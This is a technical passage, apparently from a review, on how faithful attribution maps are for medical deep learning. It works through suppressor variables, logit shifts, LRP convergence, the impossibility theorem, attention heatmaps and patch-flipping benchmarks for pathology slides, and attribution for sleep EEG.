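a = Σₓ · w / Var(ŝ)

Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and ŝ is the model's output. If s and d each have variance 1, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1 and their covariance is 1. The output also has variance 1, so

a₁ = 2 · 1 + 1 · (−1) = 1

a₂ = 1 · 1 + 1 · (−1) = 0

The pattern (1, 0) correctly places the signal in the first electrode only, but it is a poor guide to the model. Unplugging the second electrode because of its zero would put the whole heartbeat back into the score. A third electrode with a noisy copy of s would get a pattern value of 1 even though the model gives it no weight. Readers therefore need the weights to understand the model and the pattern to understand the recordings.

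Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on 100 simulated 64-channel datasets. The patterns correlated with the true map of the signal at 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.76 for the classifiers' weights. Penalties that shrink weights or set many of them to zero helped somewhat, but large weights remained in a corner of the grid with no relevant activity.

The formula holds for linear models when the remaining noise is uncorrelated with the extracted signal. If the model extracts the signal badly, the remaining noise appears in the pattern too. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses the formula within these limits, applying it to linear decoders of signals recorded inside the skull. A deep convolutional network has no single weight vector to put into the formula.

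*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores that many popular methods give on a similar problem with two inputs. When the noise in the inputs is correlated, the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one input) all give the suppressor a non-zero score. So does a removal test, because deleting the suppressor makes the predictions worse. The pattern and a few other methods, which use the statistics of the training data as well as the model, give it a score of zero.

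Wilming and colleagues count a non-zero score as an error, because they call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the label. That definition suits a search for signs of disease but not an audit of the software, where a zero for x₂ would hide something the model depends on. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) raises a more practical concern about counterfactual explanations, which list changes to the input that would alter the output. If one of those changes is to a suppressor, making it in a real patient may do nothing to the disease.

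It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same behaviour in simulations, including with SHAP and LRP, but states that the effect is hard to estimate in real applications. It is likely in EEG, since neighbouring electrodes share interference. A pathology network might also measure the darkness of nuclei relative to the overall strength of the stain. Background tissue should then receive some attribution even though it shows no disease.

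### The same probabilities from different logits

Networks with several classes usually turn their logits S₁, S₂, ... into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that this number can depend on the input. For any function g(x), a network with logits Sᵢ(x) + g(x) gives the same probabilities as the original on every image. But each logit's gradient changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

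For example, suppose a slide classifier produces logits of 3, 1 and 0, which give the first class a probability of 0.84. If we add five times the brightness of one corner pixel to every logit, and that brightness is 0.8, the logits become 7, 5 and 4, but the probability is still 0.84. The gradient of each logit with respect to that pixel rises by 5, so the pixel may now be the brightest spot on the map.

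*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with an altered VGG19 trained on photographs. Heatmaps computed from its logits highlighted the upper left corner regardless of the image's class, while those computed from its probabilities were the same as before the alteration.

The altered logit depends on the corner, so the map is faithful to the logit but not to the classification, which is what the user normally wants explained. Explaining the difference between two logits avoids this mismatch, because g cancels out. A two-class network with a single logit doesn't have the problem, because each probability corresponds to only one value of that logit.

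The logarithm of the probability is also unaffected by g, but its gradient is close to zero when the network is nearly certain, so a little noise can dominate the map. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that adding a tiny, very fast wave such as 0.001 · sin(10,000x) changes the training error by at most 0.001 but changes the gradient by up to 10.

Nobody would add such functions to a hospital's network by accident, but the usual training error depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine g, and which g ordinary training produces is an open question. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that gradients look sensible because the logits also happen to capture what typical images of each class look like. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on small photographs with this property strengthened or weakened. Strengthening it made the gradients better at finding pixels that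 could be replaced without loss of accuracy, and weakening it made them worse.

The strengthened network's gradients also found such pixels for the ordinary network better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. A map taken from a different network can't trace the ordinary network's computation, so a good result in a removal test may partly reflect what the images look like.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise against logit gradients, and recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy, not logits, in removal tests. However, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient-based and integration-based methods localised better with logits than with probabilities. Logit maps can be arbitrary, but this result suggests that they often aren't in networks nobody has tampered with. The difference between two logits still seems the safer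 choice, because g cancels out and the gradient doesn't vanish merely because the network is confident.

### Relevance rules that lose the later layers

Some methods alter the backward signal so much that the last layers barely affect the map. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) explains why this happens with the z⁺-rule, a version of LRP that divides relevance only among positive contributions. In the earlier example, a unit with relevance 6 received contributions of 4, 1 and −2. The z⁺-rule gives these inputs relevances of 4.8, 1.2 and 0, whereas the ε-rule gave them 8, 2 and −4.

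Each step back through a layer therefore multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. In a toy network with two units in every layer, the first unit might always pass 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. An explanation of class A starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and an explanation of class B starts with all of it on the second.

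| Layers passed | Relevance for class A | Relevance for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.40 and 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61 and 0.39 | 0.52 and 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.583 and 0.417 | 0.556 and 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.572 and 0.428 | 0.570 and 0.430 |

After five layers, the two classes have almost the same map. Sixt and colleagues prove that such convergence generally occurs in long products of non-negative matrices if the matrices approach a limit that has no zero column and no two columns at right angles. Once the product has converged, the later layers can change only the map's scale or sign. The map still depends on the image and the early layers, so it can trace the outlines of nuclei convincingly without showing why the network chose a class.

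The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues also measured the effect in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network. Every altered backpropagation method they tested converged except DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance mix, and it also converged when they removed this mixing. The ε-rule avoids this convergence in ReLU networks because it equals gradient times input there. A rule that weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by 1 still converged. Much larger weights prevented convergence but gave noisy maps.

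Guided backpropagation and deconvolution fail differently because they apply an extra ReLU during the backward pass. Sixt and colleagues cite a separate analysis of guided backpropagation by Nie and colleagues (2018), which is consistent with their own results.

Defenders of LRP can reply that users need not apply the z⁺-rule in every layer. Composite LRP uses different rules at different depths, typically the ε-rule in the fully connected layers near the output and rules that favour positive contributions in the convolutional layers. This preserves class information in the fully connected layers, where convergence is otherwise fastest. Convolutional layers mix relevance more slowly. A one-by-one filter doesn't mix positions, so relevance converges separately at each one. A composite map can therefore still show roughly where the evidence for a class was, even if the finer detail no longer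 depends on the class.

But three-by-three filters overlap, and Sixt and colleagues found considerable convergence in ResNet-50 even with composite rules. ResNet-50 has many convolutional layers and only one fully connected layer, so the ε-rule protects little of the network. The defence seems stronger for networks like VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) gives a broader theory that doesn't require non-negative matrices and also covers guided backpropagation. It explains that the maps are insensitive to the network's weights because they become aligned with the input over the layers, and it predicts that changing the weights will change the map if this breaks the alignment. The paper also reports that many of these methods do well in occlusion-type tests even though they are insensitive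 to the weights. Both can be true if the evidence the network uses is usually on the most conspicuous object in the image.

### The impossibility theorem

Integrated gradients and SHAP avoid the flat-gradient problem by comparing the input with a baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this comparison has a drawback. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it.

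The theorem is about what a user can infer from the attribution alone about the model's behaviour near the input, such as whether raising a feature a little would raise the output, or whether the output responds to the feature at all. Three functions of one variable, x, show why this is difficult. All equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 2, so any complete method gives x an attribution of 1.

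| Function | Attribution at x = 2 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − relu(1 − x) | 1 | None |
| x / 2 | 1 | Output rises |
| 3 · relu(x) − 5 · relu(x − 1) | 1 | Output falls |

The proof generalises this by showing that, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, some model has both. This is possible because the model's outputs between the neighbourhood and the baseline can be chosen to produce that value. The theorem therefore requires a baseline with some weight outside the neighbourhood and a family of models rich enough to contain these constructions. A black baseline image normally meets the first condition, and ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second.

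"No better than random guessing" has a specific meaning here. Imagine a user who decides from the attribution whether a network is sensitive to a feature. Sensitivity is the user's chance of recognising a network that responds to it, and specificity is the chance of recognising one that doesn't, each for the least favourable network in the family. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

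A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and always answering "sensitive" scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The bound doesn't imply that integrated gradients are wrong half the time on networks people train in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also examined average performance. In a simple family of curves with random coefficients, the sign of a complete and linear attribution was wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained convolutional networks on three standard sets of small images and tested how well attributions predicted the change in output when one pixel changed by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance, as did the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. These results are less relevant to medicine than the theorem, because clinicians care about lesions rather than single pixels, and the theorem extends to groups of features.

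The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM's values don't have to add up to any particular total. In the earlier two-by-two example they added up to 6, while the logit was 4. The theorem also doesn't cover the ε-rule of LRP in networks with biases, where the rule isn't complete. In both cases, this only means that this particular proof doesn't apply.

Attribution methods can still answer several questions. If the model is linear, all the usual methods recover its behaviour. For small enough changes to the input, the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output responds. Integrated gradients are still a valid way to divide the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline among the input features, if the user wants that division.

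For larger changes, the user can run the network on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if the output cannot change faster than a known rate. Suppose that rate is 1, and the user wants to know whether a change of up to 5% in one pixel can move the output by 1%. By their formula, five random trials are enough to detect a sensitive network with 92% probability and no false alarms. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features, so for ten pixels that may act jointly, detection above 90% takes about 20,000. A user testing one particular edit needs far fewer. The engineer who erased the marker from the chest X-ray needed only one extra run to learn the effect of that edit.

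A recent preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking leaves no pair of features unranked, and does not refer to the sum of the attributions. The core proof needs only the Rashomon property, which means roughly that equally good models can rely on different features. For example, if two neighbouring electrodes record the same spindle, one trained network may rely mostly on the first electrode and a retrained one on the second. A faithful ranking then has to change between the two networks. A ranking that stays the same has to be wrong about one of them or leave the pair unranked.

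The preprint has a machine-checked proof, but its worked examples use decision-tree ensembles and a linear method, not convolutional networks. A hospital that runs one fixed network can accept an unstable ranking as long as it is faithful to that network. Instability is a bigger problem for a researcher who wants to report which electrode matters for detecting spindles, because the answer may change with the next training run.

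## Heatmaps for pathology slides

A slide heatmap normally gives one colour to each patch, not to each pixel. Most show attention weights, which many slide networks already compute to make a prediction. But an attention weight does not show whether a patch raised or lowered the score that the map is meant to explain, so a patch with a high weight may have lowered it.

### From patches to a slide score

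Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, describe the usual pipeline. Their patches are 256 × 256 pixels at 20× magnification, or about 0.13 mm on a side. An encoder, often kept frozen while the rest of the model trains, turns each patch k into a list of numbers hₖ, called its embedding. An aggregator merges all the embeddings into one list z for the slide. A head then turns z into the output, which may be a logit for each class, a continuous value such as a gene's activity, or a survival risk.

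The aggregator has to cope with any number of patches in any order. Taking the average embedding meets this requirement, but a lesion that fills 17 of 10,000 patches then contributes only 0.17% of z. Taking the maximum patch score meets it too, but each training update then learns from only one patch per slide. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed a weighted average whose weights the network learns:

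z = Σₖ aₖ · hₖ

aₖ = exp(wᵀ tanh(V·hₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(wᵀ tanh(V·hⱼ))

The matrix V and the vector w, which are learned with the rest of the model, give each patch one number. The softmax turns these numbers into positive attention weights that sum to 1. Three patches with the numbers 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the weights sum to 1, the scale of z doesn't depend on how many patches the slide has. Tanh is almost linear between −1 and 1, which may limit what the weights can express, so a gated version multiplies the tanh term by a sigmoid term with its own learned matrix.

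Ilse and colleagues were fairly careful about what the attention weights mean. They used yes-or-no labels, where a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is. In a positive bag, the positive instances should ideally get the high weights. Ilse and colleagues called the attention network a proxy for a classifier that scores each instance, but acknowledged that it doesn't produce such scores.

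### CLAM and later attention maps

*Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (Lu, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) presents CLAM, a widely used open-source package that uses attention pooling. Its pretrained convolutional encoder shrinks the data nearly 200-fold, so training on thousands of slides takes hours on an ordinary workstation.

CLAM changes the attention step by giving each class its own attention branch, so a model for three subtypes of kidney cancer computes three sets of weights and three versions of z. It also trains the network to sort the most and least attended patches of each class into separate clusters, using the slide's label in place of the missing patch labels. If the subtypes exclude one another, CLAM treats the most attended patches in the wrong classes' branches as false evidence.

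The models' average AUC was 0.991 for kidney cancer subtypes, 0.956 for lung cancer subtypes and 0.953 for metastases in lymph nodes. The AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. To draw a heatmap, the software colours each patch's position on the slide by its attention score. Lu and colleagues write that these maps show the relative contribution of every tissue region to the prediction, which is a stronger claim than the "proxy" of 2018. High accuracy doesn't support the claim about contributions, because a network can be accurate whatever its attention map looks like.

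The separate branches address the objection that a single set of weights can't show which class a patch supports. But a weight in one subtype's branch still shows only how much of the patch enters that branch's z. The head may then count the patch for or against the subtype. The clustering task encourages the weight to agree with how the head counts the patch, but doesn't guarantee it.

Later aggregators let patches exchange information before the pooling step. In a Transformer-based aggregator such as TransMIL, each layer has a matrix A of attention weights between every pair of patches, plus an extra "class token" whose final state represents the slide. There is no longer a single list of weights to plot. A common solution is attention rollout, which averages each layer's parallel attention matrices and then combines the layers. For two layers,

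Ã = (0.5·A₂ + 0.5·I) · (0.5·A₁ + 0.5·I)

The identity matrix I stands for the part of each token that a layer copies forward unchanged. The heatmap is the class token's row of Ã.

Suppose that in the second layer the class token draws 0.6 from patch A, 0.2 from patch B and 0.2 from itself. Mixing with the identity matrix I halves the shares of A and B to 0.3 and 0.1. In the first layer, A draws 0.8 from B and the rest from itself, so after mixing it is 0.6 A and 0.4 B, while B draws only on itself. Rollout gives A a value of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and B a value of 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.22. B ranks above A, although the class token draws three times as much from A in the second layer. Rollout tracks where information could have come from, but leaves out what the other parts of each layer did with it.

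MambaMIL processes the patches as a sequence with a Mamba layer, then applies attention pooling. Its heatmaps show the pooling weights. By the pooling stage, each patch's embedding contains information from other patches, so a high weight may partly reflect tissue elsewhere on the slide.

### When the most attended patch lowers the score

Take attention MIL with the simplest possible head, a weighted sum of the numbers in z with no bias: S = u · z. Since z is an average of embeddings, the slide's logit is an average of patch scores:

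S = Σₖ aₖ · sₖ, where sₖ = u · hₖ

A slide might have two patches. The first has an attention weight of 0.7 and a class score of −1, and the second has a weight of 0.3 and a score of 4. The slide's score is then 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 4 = 0.5.

The attention map is brightest on the first patch. If we remove that patch, the softmax renormalises the remaining weight from 0.3 to 1, and the slide's score rises to 4. A pathologist using the map to find evidence for the class would be looking at tissue that lowered the score.

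| Measure | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Score of the patch on its own | −1 | 4 |
| Weight × score | −0.7 | 1.2 |
| Fall in slide score when the patch is removed | −3.5 | 1.5 |

Only attention ranks the first patch highest. The other three measures agree on the order of the patches but not on the amounts. Removing the first patch changes the score by 3.5, five times its contribution, because its weight shifts to the second patch. Removing patch k changes the slide's score by aₖ(S − sₖ) / (1 − aₖ), so the score rises if the patch scores below the slide as a whole and falls if it scores above. For example, a patch that scores 0.4 contributes positively to a slide that scores 0.5, but removing it raises the slide's score.

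Attention maps work better when little on the slide counts against the class. If the heavily weighted patches all have positive scores, a high weight usually means a large contribution. Finding a metastasis in a lymph node may be close to this case, since normal tissue elsewhere on the slide doesn't rule one out.

### Two alternatives: xMIL-LRP and single patches

In *xMIL*, Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) argue that it is a mistake to look for a hidden yes-or-no label for each patch on most slides. Some benign and malignant growths look alike within a single patch. A slide can also contain conflicting evidence, such as a strong immune response that favours longer survival next to an aggressive tumour pattern that favours shorter survival. A gene mutation may change both the tumour and the surrounding tissue, so a model has to consider them together.

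They propose an evidence score for each patch instead. It may depend on the other patches, its sign shows whether the patch supports or opposes the output, and a larger value means a stronger effect. To estimate it, they carry the slide's output back to the patches with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The extra ingredient is a rule for attention, which treats the weights as constants on the way back. If d labels one of the numbers in an embedding, and R(z_d) is the relevance that z_d received from the head, then

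R(hₖ,d) = (aₖ · hₖ,d / Σᵢ aᵢ · hᵢ,d) · R(z_d)

With the linear head, R(z_d) is u_d · z_d and the denominator equals z_d, so z_d cancels, leaving aₖ · u_d · hₖ,d. Summing over d gives aₖ · sₖ, so xMIL-LRP assigns −0.7 and 1.2 to the two patches, which sum to the slide's score of 0.5. In a Transformer, the same rule applies in every attention block. As with LRP elsewhere, the sum is exact only if no relevance goes to biases.

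Because xMIL-LRP holds the attention weights constant, its map shows how the model used them but doesn't explain why they had those values. The map leaves out that the first patch also lowers the score by taking attention away from the second. The gradient includes this effect. Raising the first patch's number before the softmax changes the slide's score at a rate of 0.7 × (−1 − 0.5) = −1.05.

The single-patch method, which Hense and colleagues take from Early and colleagues, is much simpler. It runs the model on a bag containing only one patch and uses the output as that patch's score. In the example, the scores are −1 and 4. The method needs one short pass per patch. A more thorough method that samples combinations of patches takes time proportional to the square of the number of patches, which is impractical for 10,000 patches.

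The single-patch map's weakness is that it ignores the rest of the slide. If the slide had a third patch with a score of 10 but an attention weight of only 0.001, that patch would be the brightest spot on the map, although removing it would change the slide's score by only about 0.01.

Hense and colleagues first compared the methods on bags of handwritten digits, where they could define the correct evidence. In one task, the digits 4, 6 and 8 counted for a class and 5, 7 and 9 counted against it. They measured how well each method separated supporting, opposing and irrelevant digits, with 1 as a perfect result. For attention MIL, the results were 0.42 for random scores, 0.45 for attention, 0.89 for the single-patch method, 0.91 for xMIL-LRP and 0.93 for integrated gradients.

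In a harder task, a digit counted only if the bag also contained its neighbour, so a 4 was evidence if there was also a 3 and irrelevant otherwise. The single-patch method can't detect this dependence, but it still reached 0.73, compared with 0.77 for xMIL-LRP, a smaller gap than one might expect.

Single-patch maps failed more seriously on one real slide. The tumour was positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), but a Transformer-based model gave the slide an HPV score near 0. When the model received the patches one at a time, every patch scored between 0.95 and 0.97, so the single-patch map was almost uniform and didn't show why the slide's score was low. The xMIL-LRP map showed evidence for HPV at the tumour's border, where a pathologist found many lymphocytes (immune cells that are a known sign of HPV), and stronger evidence against it inside the tumour. The attention map didn't distinguish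 evidence for HPV from evidence against it.

### Patch flipping

MIL models accept bags with any number of patches, so a tester can remove patches instead of painting over them. Painting over part of an image can create an unnatural input, and Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that removing patches avoids this problem altogether.

The argument holds for most of the test but is weaker near its end. During training, the models saw random samples of 2,048 patches per slide, so missing tissue is normal for them. But the test removes patches in ranked order, so in its last steps only the patches at one end of the ranking remain, and the HPV slide shows that a Transformer can respond oddly to very small bags.

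The test, called patch flipping, has four steps:

1. Rank the slide's patches by their heatmap scores and split them into 100 equal groups.
2. Remove the groups one by one, starting with the most relevant, and record the model's output f after each removal.
3. Start again with the full slide and remove the least relevant groups first.
4. Compute the area under each of the two curves and subtract.

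If Xₘ is the bag after m removals, the area under a curve and the symmetric relevance gain (SRG) are

AUPC = (1/100) · Σₘ f(Xₘ), for m from 0 to 100

SRG = AUPC(least relevant first) − AUPC(most relevant first)

If a map is faithful, removing the most relevant patches first lowers the model's output quickly, while removing the least relevant first keeps it high, so the SRG is large. A random ranking gives an SRG near zero on average. The test can be run without expert outlines.

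The two-patch slide needs only two removals, so we divide by 2 instead of 100. An empty bag scores 0. Under the attention map's ranking, removing the most relevant patch first gives outputs of 0.5, 4 and 0, and an area of 2.25. Removing the least relevant first gives 0.5, −1 and 0, and an area of −0.25. The SRG is −0.25 − 2.25 = −2.5. The single-patch method and xMIL-LRP both rank the patches in the opposite order, so each has an SRG of +2.5.

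The single-patch method has an advantage in this test when the aggregator is attention MIL with a linear head. The bag's score is then a weighted average of the single-patch scores of the patches that remain, so removing the highest-scoring patch can never raise it. Removing patches in xMIL-LRP order doesn't guarantee this. xMIL-LRP ranks a patch with weight 0.5 and score 1 above one with weight 0.1 and score 4, because the products of weight and score are 0.5 and 0.4.

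### The 2026 benchmark

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues ran patch flipping in 60 settings, one for each combination of ten datasets, three aggregators (attention MIL, TransMIL and MambaMIL) and two encoders (UNI2 and Virchow2, both pretrained on hundreds of thousands of slides or more).

| Task | What the model predicts | Performance on test slides |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Lymph node metastasis (CAMELYON16) | AUC 0.97–1.00 |
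| Classification | Lung cancer subtype | AUC 0.86–0.98 |
| Classification | HPV in head and neck cancer | AUC 0.88–0.92 |
| Classification | TP53 mutation in lung cancer | AUC 0.62–0.71 |
| Regression | Activity of the gene AURKA in breast cancer | Correlation 0.65–0.69 |
| Regression | Score for a DNA repair defect (HRD) in breast cancer | Correlation 0.60–0.63 |
| Survival | Breast, brain, kidney and colorectal cancer (four datasets) | C-index 0.58–0.76 |

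The C-index is the share of comparable patient pairs that the model puts in the right order, so random guessing again scores 0.5. Some of these models predict poorly. Patch flipping can still test their heatmaps, because it compares each map with the model's output rather than the ground truth. But a faithful map of a poor model may reveal little about the disease.

Heatmaps for regression models need a reference value, because a score is only "high" relative to something. Doctors use a cutoff of 42 for the HRD score, so the team trained the HRD models to predict the difference from 42. Positive patches then push the prediction above the cutoff and negative ones push it below.

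The benchmark compared six methods and a random ranking. For each slide, the method with the highest SRG got rank 1 and the lowest got rank 7.

| Method | Mean rank over all settings |
|---|---|
| Single patch | 1.8 |
| LRP | 2.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.8 |
| Gradient times input, attention, squared gradient | 4.4 to 5.9 |

The top three methods did much better than the rest with nearly every task, aggregator and encoder. The bottom three fell in the same statistical group as the random ranking. Differences among the top three were smaller and depended mostly on the aggregator. The single-patch method did best for attention MIL and MambaMIL, and LRP did best for TransMIL, where patches interact most. In predicting kidney cancer survival with TransMIL and Virchow2, for example, LRP had a mean rank of 1.4, compared with 2.3 for the next-best methods.

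Attention was more competitive in classification than in regression or survival. In two of the CAMELYON16 settings, one with attention MIL and one with MambaMIL, attention was statistically indistinguishable from integrated gradients. This fits the earlier point about metastases, but it also reflects how poorly integrated gradients performed in classification.

Klauschen and Müller, who co-authored the benchmark, helped invent LRP and co-founded Aignostics, a pathology software company. Their involvement could have biased the benchmark towards LRP, but this is less of a concern because the much simpler single-patch method won overall.

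The results for integrated gradients are harder to reconcile with the 2024 study, in which Hense and colleagues also removed patches from slides, most relevant first. With TransMIL, integrated gradients did about as badly as a random order on all four datasets in that study, but clearly better than random in 2026. The encoder and some details of the Transformer had changed, and either may be responsible. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues sensibly advise developers to run the test on their own model rather than rely on the average ranking.

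They also expect their findings to carry over to variants of the three aggregators, but they didn't test additive MIL, whose slide score is by design a sum of patch scores, or CLAM's separate branches for each class.

Patch flipping tests only whether a map ranks patches in the order of their effect on the output. A map could get the order right and still overstate one patch's effect tenfold. The test also gives each patch a single score, so it can't show that two patches matter only in combination.

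### Comparing maps with measured gene activity

A heatmap that is faithful to the model may still not match the biology. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues checked this using spatial transcriptomics, which measures gene activity at many points across a piece of tissue. They had four breast cancer slides from four patients, with a measurement for each patch.

In one study, researchers cut four slides into regions of up to 10 × 10 patches and added up each gene's activity over each region. They trained a TransMIL model to predict this total from the image, without giving it the values for individual patches. The training regions came from three slides, and the researchers then drew heatmaps for the fourth. The predicted totals correlated with the true ones at 0.80 for the gene FASN and 0.75 for ERBB2.

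For FASN, maps from LRP, integrated gradients and the single-patch method correlated with the measured activity at 0.54 to 0.78 on three of the four slides. On the remaining slide, LRP failed and the other two did moderately well. Correlations for ERBB2 were less consistent, at 0.37 to 0.64 on two slides, about 0.3 on another and about 0.15 on the last. Attention maps did worse for both genes.

This is encouraging, but the test was favourable. The target was a sum over patches, which suits methods that score each patch separately. The team also chose the two genes partly because a model could predict their activity well. If a gene is more active in the tumour, a map could reach a fair correlation just by separating tumour from other tissue.

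### What an HPV model looks for

Maps can also help sort slides by the kind of evidence a model relies on. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues took a TransMIL model that predicts HPV with an AUC of 0.90 and kept the 10% of patches with the highest LRP scores on each HPV-positive slide. Other software then counted the cells of each type in those patches, inside and outside the tumour. Clustering the slides by these counts gave four groups and one outlier.

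- In the first group, immune cells inside the tumour made up 44% of the cells in the top patches. A pathologist confirmed dense infiltration by lymphocytes, a known sign of HPV.
- The second group had many immune cells outside the tumour, and every slide came from the tonsil. HPV tumours are common there, so the model may have learned to recognise the location.
- In the third group, 74% of the cells were tumour cells. On five of these slides the pathologist found no typical signs of HPV, and saw features that usually suggest its absence.
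- The fourth group had no clear pattern.

The third group is the most interesting scientifically, because the model may have found a sign of HPV that pathologists don't know. The second group matters more to a hospital, since a model that recognises tonsils could fail on HPV-negative tonsil tumours. The evidence for either reading is weak. There were only about 40 HPV-positive slides, and the cell counts describe what the top patches contain, which may differ from what the model responds to. The tonsil is also full of immune cells, so almost any patch from outside the tumour would show them. Testing the model on HPV-negative tonsil tumours would be a more direct check.

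### Inside the patch

All these maps trace the score back only as far as the encoder's output. They can show that a patch raised the score, but not which feature of the patch was responsible. A patch 0.13 mm wide contains many cells, and the encoder might have responded to the shape of their nuclei, the strength of the stain or a blurred area.

LRP can in principle continue through the encoder and spread a patch's relevance over its pixels. In the two-patch example, it would divide the first patch's relevance of −0.7 among that patch's pixels. Hense and colleagues mention earlier work that did this for blood cancer, where the bag is a patient's blood smear and each instance is an image of one cell. That work used more than 100,000 cell images. It compared LRP with Grad-CAM and two methods that restrict how much information reaches the network, and checked the resulting maps against a medical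 expert's annotations.

Propagating relevance through the encoder brings back problems of deep networks that patch-level maps largely avoid. An aggregator and its head have only a few layers, while an encoder may have dozens, and some LRP rules lose class information over that many layers. A good patch-flipping result for the aggregator therefore doesn't show that a pixel map made with the same method is reliable. Some properties are also hard to show on any pixel map. If the encoder responded to overall stain colour, relevance would spread across the whole patch, and a reader could easily mistake it for noise.

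## Attribution maps for sleep EEG

A sleep-staging network usually receives a 30-second scoring epoch as 3,000 voltages, so a map over the trace has one score for each hundredth of a second. If there are several channels, each has its own row of scores. The map can show when the evidence occurred and on which channel, but it can't directly show which frequency the network responded to or whether it relied on something being absent. Researchers have mostly compared these maps by eye with the waveforms in the scoring manual, and have rarely tested whether the maps show what the network uses.

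### What a map over the trace leaves out

Suppose a map is bright between seconds 12 and 13 of an N2 epoch, where a K-complex overlaps a sleep spindle. The network may have responded to the slow wave, the 12 Hz burst, or both. The map cannot show which, because the two waveforms occupy the same 100 samples and each sample has only one score. A sleep expert will recognise both waveforms and may conclude that the network detected both.

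Attribution is even harder when the evidence is the absence of a signal. REM sleep requires low chin muscle tone, so a network might compute its REM logit as 2 minus 0.1 times the average size of the chin signal in microvolts. The chin signal averages 2 microvolts in REM, which gives a logit of 1.8, and 20 microvolts in wakefulness, which gives a logit of 0. The REM score is high only because the chin is quiet. But gradient times input gives the chin channel a total of −0.2. Replacing the channel with a flat line gives the same value, because it raises the logit to 2. Both methods therefore show the chin signal as weak evidence against REM. Integrated gradients give the channel +1.8 if the baseline is waking muscle tone, and −0.2 if it is the usual row of zeros.

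### Guided Grad-CAM on wavelet images

An attribution map can show frequency if frequency is an axis of the input. Andreotti, Phan and De Vos did this in *Visualising Convolutional Neural Network Decisions in Automated Sleep Scoring* (2018) with a wavelet transform, which measures how strong each frequency is at each moment. They turned each epoch into three images, one each for EEG, eye movements and chin muscle, with 30 rows for frequency and 300 columns for time. The recordings came from 200 healthy people aged 18 to 76. The network reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement with the human labels and 1 is perfect agreement.

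Grad-CAM alone can't separate the three signals, because the first convolutional layer combines them. Andreotti and colleagues therefore used Guided Grad-CAM, which adds detail from guided backpropagation. In their examples, the maps highlighted the alpha rhythm in Wake, K-complexes and spindles in N2, and low-frequency eye signals but not muscle signals in REM. They inspected 100 random epochs by eye and did not test the maps' faithfulness. They warned that the maps give only a partial understanding of the network.

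The differences between the maps for the three signals need particular caution, because the Grad-CAM map is the same for all three. Every difference therefore comes from guided backpropagation, which drew nearly the same picture for "cat" and "dog". Redrawing the maps for a stage that the network rejected would be a quick check. The blank muscle panel in REM is also weak evidence that the network ignored muscle tone, because muscle activity should lower a REM score and guided backpropagation blocks negative gradients on the backward pass.

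### Grad-CAM on the raw trace

SleepXAI (2022) takes the EEG voltages themselves as input. Sandhu, Koenig and colleagues rebuilt the network and described its parts in *Towards Explainable Sleep Stage Classification using Single-Channel Electroencephalogram* (2026). A convolutional encoder summarises each epoch, and further layers combine the summaries of 100 consecutive epochs. A conditional random field (CRF) then picks the most probable sequence of stages, using learned probabilities of one stage following another. On recordings from 20 healthy adults in the public Sleep-EDF collection, the accuracy was 86.8% with the CRF and 84.8% without it.

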